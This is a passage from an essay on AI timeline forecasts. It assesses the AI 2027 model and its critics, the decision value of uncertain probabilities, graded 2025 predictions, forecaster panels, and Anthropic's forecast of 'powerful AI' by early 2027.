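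Being the best available model is a weaker defence, since the best available model may still be unfit for its purpose. One commenter instead defended the model as a check on a story that its authors believed for other reasons. Roberts and Pashler asked whether the tests of psychologists' theories could have failed, and the same question applies to this check. A forecaster who can reasonably choose any percentage from 0 to 15, and either threshold, can get any wait from two to six years before adding any research speed-up, so a story set in 2027 was unlikely to fail.

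### Is doing nothing also a bet?

Titotal ended by advising people not to base life decisions on AI 2027, and to prefer plans that work under great uncertainty about AI. A reply posted soon after accepted the technical criticisms but rejected this advice. It argued that people who change nothing are also relying on a model, usually an unstated one in which the next ten years resemble the last ten. If AGI comes soon, they may lose far more than others would lose by preparing for it unnecessarily. The reply added that there may be no robust plan for public policy, because the policies worth pursuing if AGI is three years away differ from those worth pursuing if it is thirty years away.

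Inaction has consequences, and nobody can avoid acting on some probability. That is no reason to accept the probability a particular model gives, because it applies equally to every alarming forecast, good or bad. Whether a flawed probability is good enough depends on the decision it is used for.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if superhuman coders arrive by the end of 2027. It is worth taking if the chance of their arriving by then is above 2%. Someone who rejected AI 2027's model but still gave early arrival a 5% chance would also take the precaution. The argument for acting therefore succeeds, but the model contributes very little to it.

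Now suppose an adviser can spend the next few years on emergency measures or on slow reforms. The emergency measures are worth 10 if superhuman coders arrive by then and 2 if they don't. The reforms are worth nothing if they arrive and 6 if they don't. If p is the chance of early arrival, the emergency measures are better when

10p + 2(1 − p) > 6(1 − p),

that is, when p is above about 29%. Splitting the time equally is never the best choice unless the first months spent on each are worth more than later ones. The reply's claim that hedging can be a poor strategy is therefore correct. But the revised model's range of 25% to 40% lies on both sides of 29%, so the adviser's choice depends on details that the data don't settle. A model that is accurate enough to justify cheap precautions can still be inadequate for the decisions in which people most want its help.

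The reply also treats some steps with significant downsides as reasonable hedges, including saving less or putting off having children for a few years. Someone who saves less until 2028 can usually make up the difference afterward, but people who delay having children may not be able to have them later. The reply acknowledges that advisers can lose credibility if they announce an emergency that doesn't come. That would make a later, better-founded warning less effective.

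### Marking the forecasts

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reviews the group's own predictions for 2025. For each measurable quantity, it divides the pace of real progress by the pace in the AI 2027 story. Overall, real progress was about 65% as fast. The story begins in spring 2025, with coding automated at the start of 2027 and superintelligence reached by the end of that year. At 65% of the story's pace, these events would happen at the end of 2027 and in the middle of 2029.

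| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a benchmark of software repairs, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing, so the graders averaged within each category before combining the categories. A direct average of the 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The grade for time horizons also depends on which forecast is treated as the prediction. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical model run in which superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, but only 66% of the pace on the faulty graph that the team had shared.

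The lowest marks were for how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was therefore about the same as the story's starting value. The grader added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the story's forecast.

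Publishing dated predictions and grading them in public is better practice than most forecasters follow. But the grade applies to a single scenario, in which AI progresses faster than its authors' median forecasts at the time of publication, so we can't use it to judge whether their probabilities were any good.

Those probabilities have moved in both directions. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it, was late 2029. By April his median was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the project reported slightly earlier dates again, based on more than time horizons. On 10 November 2026 it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

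*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the reasons for the November change. METR had studied progress at Anthropic and estimated that it was now about twice as fast as in the past, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. On these figures, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of AI 2027. Lifland's median forecast for when an AI would outperform human researchers at AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all office work before 2028.

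If research is automated in 2027, the story's very surprising date will have been nearly right. Little of that success will be due to the curve with the shrinking doublings, because the new evidence concerns AI speeding up research, which is a separate effect in the model. Titotal could also point out that the new estimate depends heavily on whether the speed-up is closer to 1.3 or 3. Thezvi thinks automated research in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and that some people are overreacting to news they should mostly have expected. He also thinks a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes it won't.

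A forecaster's median can move later and then earlier without violating conservation of expected evidence, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction. But if one report can move the median by three years, the earlier median was a poor summary of what the forecaster knew. Readers would have learned more by asking how much probability Lifland gave to 2027.

### Panels of forecasters

Large panels have also been wrong in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the Mathematical Olympiad gold that Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet on, and the experts gave 8.6%. Across this question and three about benchmark scores, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave 24.6%.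 All four questions concerned AI progress over the same years, so the errors are closer to one mistake than to four independent ones.

Respondents to a survey about 2025 made the opposite mistake on benchmarks. According to the AI Futures Project's grading, they expected the best score on the software-repair benchmark to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Whether the panel seems too optimistic or too cautious about AI therefore depends on which measure is used.

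Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that the panel as a whole shouldn't change its views much because of the overshoot. It found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone could expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is distant, if they believe benchmarks measure little of what a job requires. According to Epoch, this is a central disagreement between Lifland and Mechanize, the company whose founders criticized the argument for AI catastrophe. A benchmark result can therefore test Lifland's timeline but is hardly evidence for or against Mechanize's.

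### Anthropic's forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at many times human speed. Redwood Research pointed out that the forecast was too vague to score and proposed a stricter version. In this version, powerful AI must be able to do AI research with virtually no human help, nearly all the scientific research that people can do remotely at most companies, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. The forecast has failed if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

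Redwood Research also worked out what would have to happen on the way, mainly by compressing AI 2027's story into 60% of the time.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | Engineering almost fully automated | Virtually all |

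With these milestones, people could start checking the forecast within months instead of waiting until 2027. But Anthropic didn't write them, so if AI missed one, Anthropic could reply that it had expected slower progress at first and a larger jump later. For this reason, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish its own milestones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an interim prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Redwood Research thought this hadn't come true and was a poor test in any case. The share of lines AI writes is easy to count but doesn't measure well how much useful work gets done. Some Anthropic employees said AI made them only 20% to 40% faster, even though it probably wrote most of the code they committed.

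In late 2025 Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, largely because METR's trend pointed to AI handling much shorter tasks by then than powerful AI would need to. Redwood's later work found that time horizons on easily checked software tasks were 20 times those on METR's tasks. It had expected them to be about four times as long, and it concluded that progress in 2026 would be faster than it had thought.

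The evidence by late November 2026 was mixed. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled is hard to compare with the milestones, because engineers could become five times faster without research speeding up as much if experiments still had to wait for computing power. Amodei's description of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. As thezvi reports in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same newsletter describes AIs as remarkably bad at writing.

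Anthropic never attached a number to its forecast, and its statements vary between "we expect" and "could". Redwood Research reads them as a 50% chance. On that reading, the logarithmic score would put Anthropic about 3.1 bits ahead of Redwood Research's original 6% if powerful AI arrived by the deadline, and about 0.9 bits behind if it didn't. A forecaster who says 50% should expect to be wrong half the time, so a failure alone would be weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic then decided that it had meant something else by powerful AI.
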